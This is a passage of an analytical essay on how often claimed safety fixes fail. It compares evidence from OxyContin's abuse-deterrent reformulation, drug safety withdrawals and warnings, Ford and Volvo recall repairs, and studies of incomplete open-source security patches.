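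In a petition to the FDA, Purdue Pharma (2012) wrote that monitoring data were "already confirming" less misuse and abuse of the new tablets. The FDA disagreed that the data showed this. Purdue stood to gain commercially if the new tablets were judged less prone to abuse. On the day it approved the new label, the FDA announced that it would not approve generic copies of the old tablet, because the old version offered the same pain relief with more potential for abuse.

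The FDA presented the results of four required studies to its advisers in September 2020, ten years after the switch. Two used data from people in or entering addiction treatment, one used calls to poison centres, and one used insurance claims. In one treatment study, abuse of OxyContin fell by 27% among 63,528 people, according to Fierce Pharma's *Purdue Pharma's reformulated OxyContin may not curb opioid abuse, FDA panel says*. The FDA called the findings mixed, partly because the study had not recorded how people took the drug. Calls to poison centres about OxyContin abuse also fell, but the agency could not separate the new tablet's effect from wider trends, such as changes in how doctors prescribed opioids.

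FDA reviewers found "fairly compelling" evidence of less snorting and injecting, though mainly among people with advanced addictions, as Worst Pills, Best Pills reported. The advisers voted 20 to 7, with one abstention, that the new tablet had meaningfully reduced abuse by routes other than swallowing, according to Awesome Capital's *FDA Panel* (2020). Only 2 of the 28 thought it had reduced abuse overall, and only one thought it had reduced overdoses.

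The overdose vote was a judgement on Purdue's evidence and does not rule out that some overdoses were prevented. The insurance study followed patients who were prescribed OxyContin, so it was poorly suited to detecting any benefit to people who bought tablets from a dealer. But the claim about injecting and snorting, which the FDA had allowed on the label, had held up. Anyone counting failed claims would have to record it as a success, even if the people who stopped injecting OxyContin were now injecting something more dangerous.

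### Heroin deaths after the switch

American heroin deaths changed little in the decade before 2010, then more than tripled by 2014, from 1.0 to 3.4 per 100,000 people. The price of heroin, which is also an opioid, had fallen from over $3,000 per pure gram in 1981 to under $500 in 2012, after inflation. Purdue's own monitoring found an early sign that people were switching to heroin, an increase in calls to poison centres about the drug, according to Citeline's *OxyContin Abuse-Deterrent Formulation Has Addicts Switching To Heroin*.

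Researchers also asked OxyContin users in treatment how they had responded to the new tablet. A third had replaced it with other drugs, and 70% of that group had switched to heroin. Only 3% had stopped abusing drugs. These answers show that some users switched, but people in treatment are not typical, and the survey cannot measure how much of the national rise in deaths the reformulation caused.

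Alpert and colleagues tried to measure this by comparing states. They reasoned that the new tablet should matter most where most people had been misusing the old one. Between 2004 and 2009, the share of people misusing OxyContin ranged from 0.26% in Illinois to 1.15% in Rhode Island. Their basic model is:

heroin death rate (state *s*, year *t*) = α*ₛ* + γ*ₜ* + δ*ₜ* × earlier misuse*ₛ* + error

α accounts for lasting differences between states, and γ for anything that affected the whole country in a given year. The number of interest, δ, is the extra heroin deaths associated with each additional percentage point of earlier misuse. If the reformulation pushed people towards heroin, δ should stay near zero until 2010 and then rise.

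In the study's preferred estimate, each additional percentage point of OxyContin misuse before the reformulation meant about 2.5 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people by 2013. This implies that the reformulation added about 2.2 more heroin deaths per 100,000 in Rhode Island than in Illinois. The national rate had recently been about 1 per 100,000.

Heroin deaths rose by 101% between 2010 and 2013. The model used by Alpert and colleagues predicts a rise of only 21% without the reformulation, so they attribute "as much as 80%" of the growth to the reformulation. The direction of the effect is more certain than that figure, which requires extrapolating to a state where nobody misused OxyContin, and no such state exists.

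The comparison assumes that, if Purdue had kept the old tablet, heroin deaths in high-misuse and low-misuse states would have continued on the same relative trends. Nobody can observe this directly. The trends matched before 2010, which makes the assumption plausible, but something else could have affected the high-misuse states at the same time as the reformulation.

One possible explanation for the rise in heroin deaths is Florida's crackdown on "pill mills", clinics that sold opioids freely, often to people from other states. Leaving Florida out of the analysis barely changed the result, and leaving out Kentucky and West Virginia as well reduced the estimate to 2.2. Broader restrictions on painkillers are another possible explanation, but they should have had the most effect where people misused painkillers of all kinds, and only misuse of OxyContin predicted the rise.

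Compton and colleagues objected in a 2016 review that heroin use was already rising before 2010. Alpert and colleagues found a slight rise in deaths from 2007, but this gradual increase does not explain the sudden break in the trend in 2010.

A change in the heroin supply is harder to rule out. Alpert and colleagues found that heroin prices did not move differently in the high-misuse states. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because dealers expanding into those states would have pushed prices down while new customers pushed them up, and the two effects could have offset each other.

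In a 2019 journal article, Evans and colleagues used monthly data to find when the change began. They tried each month from the start of 2009 to the end of 2011 as a possible turning point, fitted one curve to the months before it and another to the months after, and selected the month with the strongest statistical evidence of a break. For heroin deaths, that month was September 2010, right after Purdue switched tablets. Oxycodone shipments stopped rising in the same quarter, while none of the seven other opioids they checked showed a significant downturn. A general change in prescribing would probably have affected some of those too.

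Evans and colleagues also sorted states by how much oxycodone pharmacies and other outlets had received before the switch and by how many people were already dying of heroin, which they took as a sign of how easy heroin was to buy. Heroin deaths accelerated most in states high on both measures, fast enough to double the earlier rate in about a year and a half. They found some sign that the Florida crackdown added to the rise, but mostly from October 2011, and calculated that it could explain at most a quarter of the increase in the states whose residents had relied on Florida's clinics.

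Together these studies make a good case that the reformulation increased heroin deaths. The evidence on total deaths is less clear. Evans and colleagues write in their abstract that "each prevented opioid death was replaced with a heroin death", but their detailed results are weaker. Combined deaths from heroin and other opioids grew more slowly after the switch in three of the four groups of states. The exception was the group where both oxycodone and heroin had been plentiful. For the country as a whole, they could not rule out one-for-one replacement, but they did not demonstrate it. Alpert and colleagues found no reduction in total overdose deaths, but their estimates were too imprecise to exclude a moderate change in either direction.

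A fix can do what its maker claimed while total harm stays the same. Purdue made OxyContin harder to inject, but its users could still get other opioids. Abuse-deterrent tablets of every brand made up only 2.2% of American opioid prescriptions in 2011, the year their use peaked, so even people who wanted pills had plenty of alternatives. If Purdue had promised fewer overdose deaths, a test confined to OxyContin would have been inadequate, because everyone who switched to heroin would have counted as a success.

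The long-run effect could differ from the short-run one. A tablet that is hard to crush might keep some people from ever starting to abuse opioids, and heroin deaths would then fall years later. Evans and colleagues roughly estimated this benefit at about 120 fewer deaths a year. But in a 2021 follow-up to the comparison of states, Powell and Pacula found that the states most exposed to the reformulation later had larger increases in deaths involving fentanyl, a much stronger synthetic opioid, and in overdose deaths overall. The assumption of parallel trends is harder to defend over this longer period, because fentanyl reached some regional heroin markets years before others.

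## Follow-up records: approved drugs and repaired cars

Drug regulators keep full lists of the drugs they approve, and several teams have used these lists for follow-up studies. Car-safety regulators keep lists of recalls, but until recently hardly anyone checked whether the cars recorded as repaired had been fixed.

### What a drug approval asserts

A regulator that approves a drug has judged that its benefits outweigh its known risks for a stated use, not that it is harmless. Most of the trials behind FDA approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to The Hospitalist. A side effect that affects one patient in 5,000 has about an 18% chance of appearing among 1,000 trial patients, yet it would harm about 200 of the first million users. Harms that take years to develop would not appear in such short trials.

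Regulators therefore keep monitoring drugs after approval. In the United States, manufacturers, health professionals and patients send reports of suspected harm to an FDA programme called MedWatch. According to *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs* (Fan, Chan and colleagues, 2022), FDA reviewers assess the reports, and the drug's label changes if the evidence is good enough. The change may be a new entry in the list of side effects or a boxed warning, the most prominent kind. The FDA can also alert doctors and patients directly through a safety communication. In the worst cases, the drug leaves the market. All these steps depend on somebody suspecting the drug, which is harder when the harm is common, such as a heart attack in an elderly patient.

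The FDA can also order the manufacturer to do more research. Of the 110 new drugs it approved from 2009 to 2012, 97 came with at least one such order, according to *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics*. But Skydel, Luxkaranayagam and colleagues (2019) point out in *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* that fewer than a third of these orders call for clinical trials, patient registries or studies that follow patients forward in time. They looked at 37 drugs that the FDA had approved without asking for any new clinical study. The companies ran 600 trials of these drugs anyway, but only 72 dealt solely with the use the FDA had first approved, and 14 of the drugs had no such trial. Most of the 600 tested the drug against other diseases, which may open a new market. A company has less to gain from retesting a claim the regulator has already accepted.

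### Four studies and what they counted

Lexchin (2014), in *How safe are new drugs?*, counted how many of the new drugs approved in Canada from 1990 to 2009 had been withdrawn for safety reasons by October 2013. Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, used a broader measure for drugs approved in the United States from 2001 to 2010, counting any drug that was withdrawn, gained a boxed warning or became the subject of a safety communication.

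*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) also counted ordinary new warnings. It covered only cancer drugs with accelerated approval, which the FDA can grant on indirect evidence, such as a shrinking tumour, before anyone has shown that patients live longer. Fan and colleagues studied orphan drugs, which mostly treat rare diseases, and counted any safety-related change to the label.

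| Study | Drugs | What counted | Share affected | Withdrawn | Time from approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexchin | 528, Canada, 1990–2009 | Withdrawal | 4.2% | 22 | Median 3.5 years to withdrawal |
| Downing and colleagues | 222, US, 2001–2010 | Withdrawal, boxed warning or safety communication | 32.0% | 3 | Median 4.2 years to first event |
| Mooghali and colleagues | 52 cancer drugs, US, 2011–2020 | The same, plus ordinary new warnings | 69.2% | 2 | Median 2.2 years to first action |
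| Fan and colleagues | 214 orphan drugs, US, 1999–2018 | Any safety-related label change | 69.2% | 0 | Mean 4.0 years to first severe event |

The highest share in the table is more than sixteen times the lowest, mostly because the definitions differ. The orphan drugs show this best, because Fan and colleagues applied several definitions to the same 214 drugs. About 69% had a label change of some kind, 14.5% had a severe event (a withdrawal, a suspension, or a new or strengthened boxed warning), and 3.7% received their first boxed warning. None was withdrawn for safety.

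Mooghali and colleagues reported a headline figure of 69%, and Downing and colleagues reported 32%, but their results are close when the same events are counted in the same kind of drug. Without ordinary warnings, the count by Mooghali and colleagues comes to six new boxed warnings, four safety communications and two withdrawals, which affect at most 12 of the 52 drugs, or 23%. In the group that Downing and colleagues followed, 21.4% of the drugs for cancer and blood diseases had an event, according to Fricker, a reporter for the site ecancer.

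A loose enough definition of failure would cover almost any drug. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* (Entwistle, Cowey and colleagues, 2026) reports "major safety concerns" for 86% of the drugs that made it from animal tests to approval, but there were only seven of these, and a lawsuit involving more than 1,000 patients was enough to count as a major concern.

### When later trouble counts against the approval

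A new warning rarely shows that a drug's approval was wrong. It adds to the known risks but usually doesn't change the overall balance of benefit and risk. Even a suspension may not show that the approval was wrong. Ponatinib, a leukaemia drug, came off the American market in 2013 because of life-threatening blood clots, but returned two months later because its benefits still outweighed its risks for the small group of patients who needed it.

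In Pharmacy Times' *Drug Safety Concerns Often Noted After Receiving FDA Approval*, Downing said the large number of new warnings showed that the FDA was taking its responsibility seriously, but he added that many patients take a drug for years before the risk becomes clear. A regulator that never looked for problems after approval would issue no new warnings, and all its approvals would appear sound.

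A new warning refutes an earlier claim if the old label denied or played down the hazard, as OxyContin's first label did with abuse. None of the four studies sorts its warnings this way. That would mean the tedious work of comparing each new warning with the old label, but without that comparison nobody can say what share of the warnings corrected a false statement rather than added a hazard the old label had not mentioned.

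Withdrawals are closer to failed claims, but they also need to be sorted by reason. Lexchin's 22 withdrawals include two drugs whose benefits proved too small to justify their risks and an antibiotic withdrawn because of how its trials were conducted. Without those three, the share falls from 4.2% to 3.6%. I would count the two drugs with disappointing benefits as failed approvals, because an approval is a claim about benefits as well as risks. They don't belong in a count of hazards that the regulator missed.

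The count also treats all 22 drugs equally, regardless of how many people took them. Rofecoxib, a painkiller, was the tenth most prescribed drug in Canada in 2003, the year before its withdrawal. Troglitazone, a diabetes drug, never went on sale in Canada because of a dispute over its price.

The share of drugs found to have safety problems also depends on how long researchers follow them. In the American study by Downing and colleagues, half the affected drugs had their first safety event more than 4.2 years after approval, so a study that ended at that point would have reported about 16% of drugs as affected instead of 32%. In Lexchin's Canadian study, the drug that took longest to be withdrawn, a synthetic form of the hormone calcitonin, was on the market for 21 years. Doctors also can't rely on a serious warning before a withdrawal, since 11 of the 22 withdrawn drugs never had one.

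Lexchin found almost the same withdrawal rate, between 3.9% and 4.4%, in each five-year period. The underlying rate may not be stable, however, because each period had only five to seven withdrawals, too few to reveal anything but a very large change. The drugs approved in 2009 had also been followed for less than five years. Meanwhile, reports of adverse reactions in Canada rose ninefold between 1998 and 2011, while prescriptions only doubled. If monitoring had improved that much and the withdrawal rate stayed flat, Lexchin suggests, the checks before approval may have become weaker, though determining whether they did would require Health Canada's internal documents.

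These studies suggest that regulators withdraw between 1% and 5% of new drugs for safety reasons, and that about a third of new drugs get a serious new warning within a decade. But these rates are for first approvals, and none of the studies follows a set of fixes. A company's claim that it has repaired a known hazard is different from a claim that a new drug is safe.

The cancer study offers weak evidence that looking harder finds more harm. The FDA had told the makers of 13 drugs to analyse safety in their follow-up studies, and 12 of those drugs later had a safety action, compared with 24 of the other 39. But the numbers are small, and the FDA may have asked for safety analyses where it already had doubts. Car recalls provide a better test, because one carmaker went back to cars it had already counted as repaired.

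### How a recall works and who checks the repair

An American carmaker that finds a safety defect must tell NHTSA within five working days, write to owners within 60 days and repair the cars for free. The carmaker chooses the remedy. NHTSA generally doesn't question that choice unless it has reason to think the remedy is inadequate, according to *NHTSA's Management of Light Passenger Vehicle Recalls Lacks Adequate Processes and Oversight* (2018), an audit by the US transport department's inspector general.

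The maker then reports for 18 months on how many vehicles it has repaired. According to NHTSA, 60% of the vehicles that major makers recalled between 2014 and 2018 had received the remedy by the fifth quarter of the recall. Failures in the other 40% up to that point aren't evidence that the remedy didn't work, because those vehicles hadn't yet received it.

The auditors found that NHTSA did not verify these completion figures, although it had the legal power to do so. Carmakers' staff typed them in from dealership data, and one company official admitted that this had caused errors. The manager of NHTSA's recall division told the auditors that it had no obligation to detect incorrect reports. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, which handles recalls of household goods, sent investigators to check about 60% of its recalls.

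NHTSA can open an investigation called a recall query if a remedy seems not to work or a recall seems to cover too few vehicles. It tries to finish these within eight months, according to NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls*. NHTSA's *Recall 19V-293 Post Remedy Failures* (2025) closed a query that had collected 63 reports. Other queries concern software. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) covers one into whether Tesla's recall had fixed its Autopilot controls. Queries are rare. *Q & A about Q's*, by the consulting firm Stout, counted 67 into the main makes of light vehicle between 2000 and mid-2015, when the industry issued hundreds of recalls a year.

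The federal auditors report that carmakers issued 1,384 recalls of light passenger vehicles from 2012 to 2016, and that NHTSA opened seven investigations into whether a remedy was adequate. That is 0.5% of the recalls, but it is not the failure rate. During the same years, NHTSA's staff noted possible safety problems with 24 other remedies. They proposed investigating five, and their managers rejected all five proposals.

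One complaint came from the owner of a vehicle that rolled over when its rear axle failed, despite a recall repair meant to prevent that failure. Government engineers inspected 22 vehicles with the same repair and found compromised axles in six. NHTSA opened no investigation and recorded no reason for that decision. The sample is small, and the engineers looked at that repair only because people had complained, so the result doesn't imply that 27% of all repairs fail. Anyone who counted failed repairs by NHTSA's investigations would have counted this recall as a success.

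Investigators can also reach the wrong answer. In November 2009 NHTSA began to examine whether Honda had recalled enough cars with airbags made by Takata, whose inflators could burst and spray metal at the people inside. Takata said the cause was a manufacturing flaw in a limited number of inflators, which it had sold only to Honda. NHTSA accepted this account from the company with the most to lose, and closed the case in May 2010. Its conclusion about the scope of the problem was wrong. By January 2018 the recalls covered an estimated 37 million vehicles from many makers, and Takata had pleaded guilty to fraud for falsifying test data.

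### Ford's repeated recalls

By 4 September 2025 Ford had issued 109 recalls in the year, far more than any other maker. Jalopnik's *Ford's Record-Setting Year Of Recalls Isn't Close To Over* (2025) lists them all and marks 26 (24%) as repeats of recalls that Ford had already carried out. This percentage is a share of the 2025 recalls, so it doesn't measure how often earlier recalls failed to fix the problem.

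The repeats were also much smaller than the other recalls. Jalopnik's figures for the 26 repeats add up to 185,824 vehicles, or 2.4% of the 7.9 million that Ford had recalled that year. Six of the repeats covered fewer than ten vehicles each.

The count of 26 is too low. Jalopnik does not mark a May recall of 2020 Expeditions and Navigators as a repeat. But these vehicles might lack an earlier fix that Ford had recorded as successful, according to its dealer notice *New Vehicle Demonstration / Delivery Hold* (2025). By July, Kelley Blue Book's *Ford Just Broke the Record for Car Recalls in a Year* (2025) had counted 33 partial repeats among 89 recalls, or 37%.

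Most of the trouble came from a service tool that dealers used to load new software into cars. The tool could report success when the installation had failed, according to Kelley Blue Book's *Dubious Record* (2025). After Ford's staff asked for an audit, the matter reached a senior review group on 26 November 2024, and Ford told NHTSA about it on 19 December. A team then checked the software in every car that Ford had logged as repaired under a series of old recalls.

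In seven recalls, between 1% and 14% of the cars logged as repaired had not been repaired. For one recall, 98.2% of the logged repairs had the correct software, according to Ford's *Chronology of Defect / Noncompliance Determination* (2025). Two other Ford filings give 98.8% for a second recall, and 97.7% and 91.6% for two more. In December 2025 the team finished with an older recall and found 89.84%, AutoInformed reported. The remaining two results, 94.1% and 86.1%, were mentioned earlier in connection with the Focus.

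These figures are close to a real base rate, because the denominator is every car Ford had logged as repaired under the recall. They probably overstate the problem, though, because Ford disclosed them when it announced new recalls, and a campaign in which every car passed would not have needed another recall.

### What made Ford look

In November 2024, the month the problem reached Ford's review group, NHTSA fined the company $165 million, the second-largest penalty in the agency's history. Ford had been too slow to recall cars with faulty rear-view cameras and had given the agency incomplete information. Under the consent order that settled the case, Ford accepted an independent overseer for at least three years and had to review every recall from the previous three years.

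The repeat recalls are less closely connected to this review than some coverage suggests. Kelley Blue Book attributes them to the review, and Ford Authority's *Here's Why Ford Has Been Issuing Recalls For Incorrect Repairs* (2025) treats the review as the key part of the order. But according to NHTSA, Ford had to make sure that its recalls were "properly scoped", meaning that they covered the right vehicles. The agency's summary does not mention checking whether dealers had done the repairs. Ford's audit also included a recall from 2017, well outside the three years. The order may not have strictly required the audit, but Ford had just paid a large penalty and was about to get an outside overseer, so it had strong reason to find its own mistakes first.

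The audit was still leading to recalls in 2026. That year Ford announced four, covering more than 125,000 vehicles, including some that its records listed as repaired although dealers had not done the work properly, according to IBTimes UK's *Ford Recall 2026* (2026). Car Dealership Guy's *Ford issues new recalls for more than 125K vehicles* reported that one of the four covered 10,742 F-150 trucks that could shift into reverse or neutral without warning. Jalopnik's *Ford Can't Even Get Recalls Right, Has To Re-Recall Over 387,000 Vehicles* reported a batch of second recalls covering three times as many vehicles as those four combined, though the two counts may overlap.

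The 2014 Ford F-150 has an especially long recall history. Its transmission could suddenly drop to a lower gear at speed, sometimes locking the rear wheels. Ford had already issued three recalls for this kind of fault when NHTSA, which had received 86 complaints about the 2014 model, opened a recall query. Autoevolution's *2014 Ford F-150 Under Investigation Over Unintended Downshift Into First Gear* cites the agency's notice, which describes a crash in which a driver hit a concrete barrier and another vehicle, and two people were hurt. Car Dealership Guy's *Ford recalls nearly 45K F-150s over incomplete prior recall repair* reports that Ford later recalled nearly 45,000 of these trucks again because its records wrongly showed that they had received a software update. Before then, an owner who looked up one of these trucks would have been wrongly told that it was fixed.

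### Bad designs and bad installations

Ford's audit found bad installations, but Volvo's problem was the remedy itself. In May 2025 Volvo recalled 413,151 vehicles to correct their rear-view camera software, and by December it had to issue a completely different remedy. *2025 Automotive Software Recalls*, from AutoSoftToday, a site that tracks such recalls, notes that the completion rate went from 92.56% back to zero because even the owners who had come in promptly had to return. Polestar needed three successive remedies for the cameras in 27,816 cars. AutoSoftToday also describes a fuel-injector fault for which the maker first tried new software alone and later had to replace the injectors too.

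A badly designed remedy can leave the hazard in every car that receives it, even if dealers install it correctly, while a bad installation affects only some of the cars and the maker can fix it by repeating the same repair.

The two kinds of failure are also found in different ways. Ford's team compared the software version in each car with the version that the recall called for, so a car with the right version would have passed even if the software didn't fix the problem. To find a bad design, someone has to test repaired cars or notice that they keep failing, as the engineers did with the rear axles. Ford's figures of 1% to 14% therefore leave out any remedy that dealers installed correctly but that did not work, and the true failure rate for those recalls could be higher.

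### Is Ford worse, or just better examined?

Without its audit, Ford would have kept counting all of these cars as repaired, and it knew of no accidents that would have revealed the error. For these recalls, at least, the measured failure rate depended on whether anyone checked for failures.

A strong objection is that Ford is simply a worse carmaker. In 2025 Ford issued 152 recalls, compared with 53 for Honda and 27 for General Motors, according to Fox Business' *Ford shatters decade-old recall record with 152 safety alerts* (2025). Kelley Blue Book concluded that Ford would have broken the annual record even without the repeats. If a third of the 152 were repeats, about 100 would remain, nearly twice Honda's total. Ford may be more willing to file small recalls (one in August covered a single Mustang), but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The faulty service tool was also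 Ford's own, so there is no reason to expect the same 1% to 14% at other companies.

Although poor workmanship explains the bad repairs, it doesn't explain why they surfaced when they did, because dealers had done many of them years earlier. Eight of Jalopnik's 26 repeats date from 14 March 2025, a week after a Ford committee approved new recalls based on the audit.

Ford had looked good by an older measure, the number of queries NHTSA opened into its recalls. By Stout's count, NHTSA opened only one query into a Ford recall between 2010 and mid-2015, the same number as for Toyota. General Motors, Chrysler, Honda and Nissan accounted for 18 of the 22 queries in that period. Ford's low count could mean that its repairs were better in those years or that nobody was checking them closely.

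Running Ford's audit at Honda or General Motors would settle the question. No other carmaker seems to have published one, and there appears to be no official figure for how often recall repairs fail across the industry. The closest thing is AutoSoftToday's unofficial tracker, which links each new software recall to any earlier attempt to fix the same defect and numbers the attempts, according to its *Announcing Rework Tracking*. The method is sensible, but it can detect a failed repair only after the carmaker has issued another recall.

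Even with a complete count of repeat recalls for 2025, the industry-wide share of repeats would largely reflect how much of their work Ford's auditors had finished. *Recalls Hit 28 Million Vehicles In 2025* (Reynolds, 2026) reports 447 recall campaigns under NHTSA's authority that year, and Ford was responsible for about a third of them.

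## Follow-up studies of security patches

Developers of open-source software publish their code and a dated log of every change, so anyone can check their fixes. Researchers have used these logs to follow thousands of security fixes. Their estimates of how often a fix fails range from under 3% to almost 25%, largely because they looked for failures in different ways.

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a program do something its owner has not allowed, such as handing over other people's files. A patch is a code change meant to fix the flaw. Vulnerabilities that become public usually receive a CVE record, a numbered entry in the shared Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures catalogue. The US National Vulnerability Database adds a severity score and links, often including one to the patch. A record that names a patch or a safe version is a safety claim, because users take it to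 mean that installing that patch or version fixes the flaw.

### Following fixes forward

The oldest estimate, which is also the highest, comes from *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (2011). Yin, Yuan and colleagues sampled fixes for bugs found after release in Linux, FreeBSD, OpenSolaris and a commercial operating system, and judged at least 14.8% to 24.4% of them incorrect, with effects on users. Developers did worst with concurrency bugs, where parts of a program running at the same time interfere with each other, and got 39% of those fixes wrong. The sample covered bugs in general, so the study gives no separate rate for security patches.

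In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches*, Li and Paxson (2017) examined 3,094 vulnerabilities whose records linked to a patch in one of 682 open-source projects. For each patch, they searched the project's log for later changes whose notes mentioned the same CVE number or the patch itself, and they found more than one change for 22% of the vulnerabilities. If developers had made all the changes for a vulnerability within 24 hours, Li and Paxson counted them as a single fix. That left 440 vulnerabilities, or 14.2% of the total, with changes spread over more than 24 hours.

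They then read a random 50 of the 440 cases by hand. In 26 the first patch was incomplete, and in 17 it had introduced a new error. Four cases had both problems. The 440 cases were 14.2% of all security fixes, so about 7% of all fixes were incomplete, about 5% introduced new errors, and roughly 11% had at least one of these problems. Because the estimate depends on only 50 cases, the share of incomplete fixes could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 9%. The estimate is also a minimum, since the search missed any later change whose author did not mention the original patch.

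Woo, Choi and Lee (2025), in *A large-scale analysis of the effectiveness of publicly reported security patches*, looked for incomplete patches without relying on a public record to identify them. They first studied 236 pairs of patches in which a public record stated that the earlier patch was incomplete. In 72% of the pairs, the later patch changed the same lines of the same function again. They then searched for that pattern in the history of 8,100 patches, checked the results by hand, and found 476 patches (5.9%) that had needed a supplementary patch.

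A supplement doesn't always mean that the hole was still open, since some developers were tidying the code or correcting a compilation error. Woo and colleagues judged that 239 of the 8,100 patches (3.0%) had needed their supplement for security reasons. That count may be too high, because a change qualified if its description contained a word such as "fix" or "bug", which programmers use for all sorts of changes. But the method also misses supplements in other parts of the code, and the 476 exclude patches already listed as incomplete in public records.

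Those 476 patches had 557 supplements, and no public vulnerability record disclosed the connection for 471 of the supplements (84.6%). This share overstates how often the connection went undisclosed, because Woo and colleagues excluded openly acknowledged cases before counting. Including those 236 pairs would lower it to about 59%. Even the lower share is a problem for anyone who copies open-source code into another program. Of 2,000 popular C or C++ projects, 95 contained code that had received a first patch but not its supplement.

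In *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?*, Qi, Li and Wang (2026) used the links in CVE records to find 25,113 vulnerabilities with an open-source patch, of which 1,646 had more than one. In 830 cases, this was only because developers had to repeat a fix in several versions or projects. But in 641 cases, or 2.6% of all the vulnerabilities, the first patch was incomplete, and in 119 (0.5%) it had introduced a new bug.

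In *x.js*, Afonso, Pereira and colleagues (2026) tested patches by attacking them, which none of the teams above did. The patches were for packages from npm, the main public library of JavaScript code. The team collected or wrote a working demonstration attack for each vulnerability, using an AI model to write many of them, and ran it against the patched version. Of 947 patches, 812 blocked the attack and 94 did not. The other 41 would not install or were no longer available. Excluding those, 10.4% of the patches failed.

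Some of the 94 may be clerical errors, in which the record names the wrong version as safe. In those cases the patch itself may be sound, but a user who trusts the record is still exposed. Afonso and colleagues also ran the 94 attacks against the latest version of each package. The attack still worked on two, which had more than 980,000 and 500,000 weekly downloads.

| Study | Fixes followed | What counted as a failure | Share |
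|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | Sampled fixes for bugs of all kinds in operating systems | Incorrect fix that affected users | 14.8–24.4% |
| Li and Paxson | Fixes for 3,094 vulnerabilities | Incomplete fix, with a later change that mentions it | About 7% |
| Li and Paxson | The same fixes | New error, with a later change that mentions the fix | About 5% |
| Woo and colleagues | 8,100 patches | Later change to the same lines, for any reason | 5.9% |
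| Woo and colleagues | The same patches | Later change to the same lines, apparently for security | 3.0% |
| Qi and colleagues | Fixes for 25,113 vulnerabilities | Incomplete fix, with the later patch linked in the same record | 2.6% |
| Afonso and colleagues | 906 patches that could be installed | Original attack still worked | 10.4% |

### Why the rates differ

Every team working on security, except Afonso and colleagues, could find only failures that had left a particular kind of trace. Qi and colleagues could find a failure only if someone had added the later patch to the original CVE record, which many developers don't bother to do. They describe one developer who had linked the wrong patch and, when a user pointed this out, replied, "I don't care much about the bookkeeping". Unsurprisingly, the method that relies most on bookkeeping produced the lowest rate.

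Changes in record-keeping can also look like changes in patch quality. Qi and colleagues found no record issued after 2020 in which the first patch had created a new vulnerability. It's more likely that such vulnerabilities now get their own CVE records than that developers have stopped introducing them. The rules for assigning CVE numbers changed at about that time to give less weight to the wishes of software makers, who may prefer to have fewer vulnerabilities recorded in their products.

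The re-test by Afonso and colleagues did not need a trace, which probably partly explains its higher rate. But it did not check for bypasses, so its 812 successes would include any patch that blocked the demonstration attack but left similar ones open.

The share of patches that need a supplement also depends heavily on the mix of software. Three projects (the Linux kernel, the remote-access program rdesktop and the image editor ImageMagick) account for 332 of the 476 such patches that Woo and colleagues found. More than 90% of the 476 were in C or C++ projects, which implies a rate of about 10% for those two languages and about 1% for the other five in the study. C and C++ require programmers to manage memory by hand, and memory errors often take more than one attempt to fix. Of all the patches studied, 1,034 fixed cross-site scripting, a common website flaw with a well-known remedy, and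 only five of those needed a supplement.

Researchers also have to decide whether a patch failed if its developer completed it the same day. Qi and colleagues give the delay for 518 of the incomplete fixes they studied, and in 336 of them the last patch came within a day of the first. Li and Paxson would have counted each of those as a single fix delivered in pieces. Under their rule, the share of incomplete fixes in the study by Qi and colleagues would fall from 2.6% to roughly 1%.

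A code change is not in itself a public claim that a problem is solved. Li and Paxson found that developers had patched more than half of the vulnerabilities more than a week before public disclosure. If developers find and fix a flaw in the patch during that time, nobody has told users anything false. Qi and colleagues describe a Linux file-system flaw whose first patch checked for numbers that were too large but let some through as negative numbers. The developers completed the patch 18 days later, before they had disclosed the vulnerability. A study of safety claims should not count this as a failure, although a study of patches does.

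Based on this evidence, probably between 3% and 10% of open-source security patches fix the vulnerability only partly. The share of public claims of a fix that prove wrong should be somewhat lower, because developers catch some incomplete patches before announcing them. The rate for closed software such as Windows could be higher or lower, but outsiders can't tell because they can't read its logs.

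### The jump in 2026

In October 2026, the security company Terra Security published a count of fixes later reported as incomplete or open to bypass. Its researcher Oren Yomtov searched every published CVE record and every security advisory reviewed by GitHub, which hosts open-source projects. Markovic (2026) reports in *Incomplete security patches show hackers where to look next* that the share of open-source fixes on GitHub that later proved broken was low and steady for years, then rose about eightfold in 2026.

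The Russian trade report *Linux чинят, а дыр становится больше* (Antipov, 2026) gives the underlying rates. From 2019 to 2025, about 0.2% of the fixes were reported as incomplete within 90 days, compared with 2.3% in 2026. The ratio is about eleven, not Terra's eight. Rounding explains only part of the gap, since the smallest ratio the rounded figures allow is nine, so Terra probably used slightly different data.

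Most of the difference between the 0.2% rate and the 7% that Li and Paxson found could come from failures that surface late or that nobody announces. If 7% of fixes are incomplete, 40% of those failures come to light within 90 days, and developers publicly acknowledge 15% of those, as in the data of Woo and colleagues, the resulting rate would be roughly 0.4%.

The same calculation shows how the reported rate could rise eightfold with no change in the quality of patches. If people found the gaps sooner and published more of what they found, Terra's figure would rise towards the actual rate. Even the 2.3% for 2026 is well below 7%.

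Terra has a commercial interest in its finding, because Yomtov advises organisations to keep testing after a scanner reports no problems, and security companies sell such tests. But he counted public records, which a rival could recount, and Afonso and colleagues, who work at universities, found a jump in the same year by a different measure. They counted recurrences, meaning new advisories for a type of flaw that the developers had already patched in the same package. Recurrences made up at most 10% of advisories in any year up to 2024, 14% in 2025 and 45% (125 of 278) in 2026, with data up to July. OpenClaw, an AI agent, accounted for 50 of the 125, but the share was still 34% without it. Terra's commercial interest is a reason to be careful with its exact multiple, but it can't explain the jump that Afonso and colleagues found.

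Heavier scrutiny is a better explanation, and the dates of the recurrences support it. Since the start of 2025, 42 recurrences had appeared in established libraries, typically 2.8 years after the previous advisory. The gap was more than a year for 25 of them, and 20 of those came out between February and May 2026, after advisories from 2019 to 2023. People probably went back to old code and searched it harder, since developers are unlikely to have damaged so many old libraries in the same few months.

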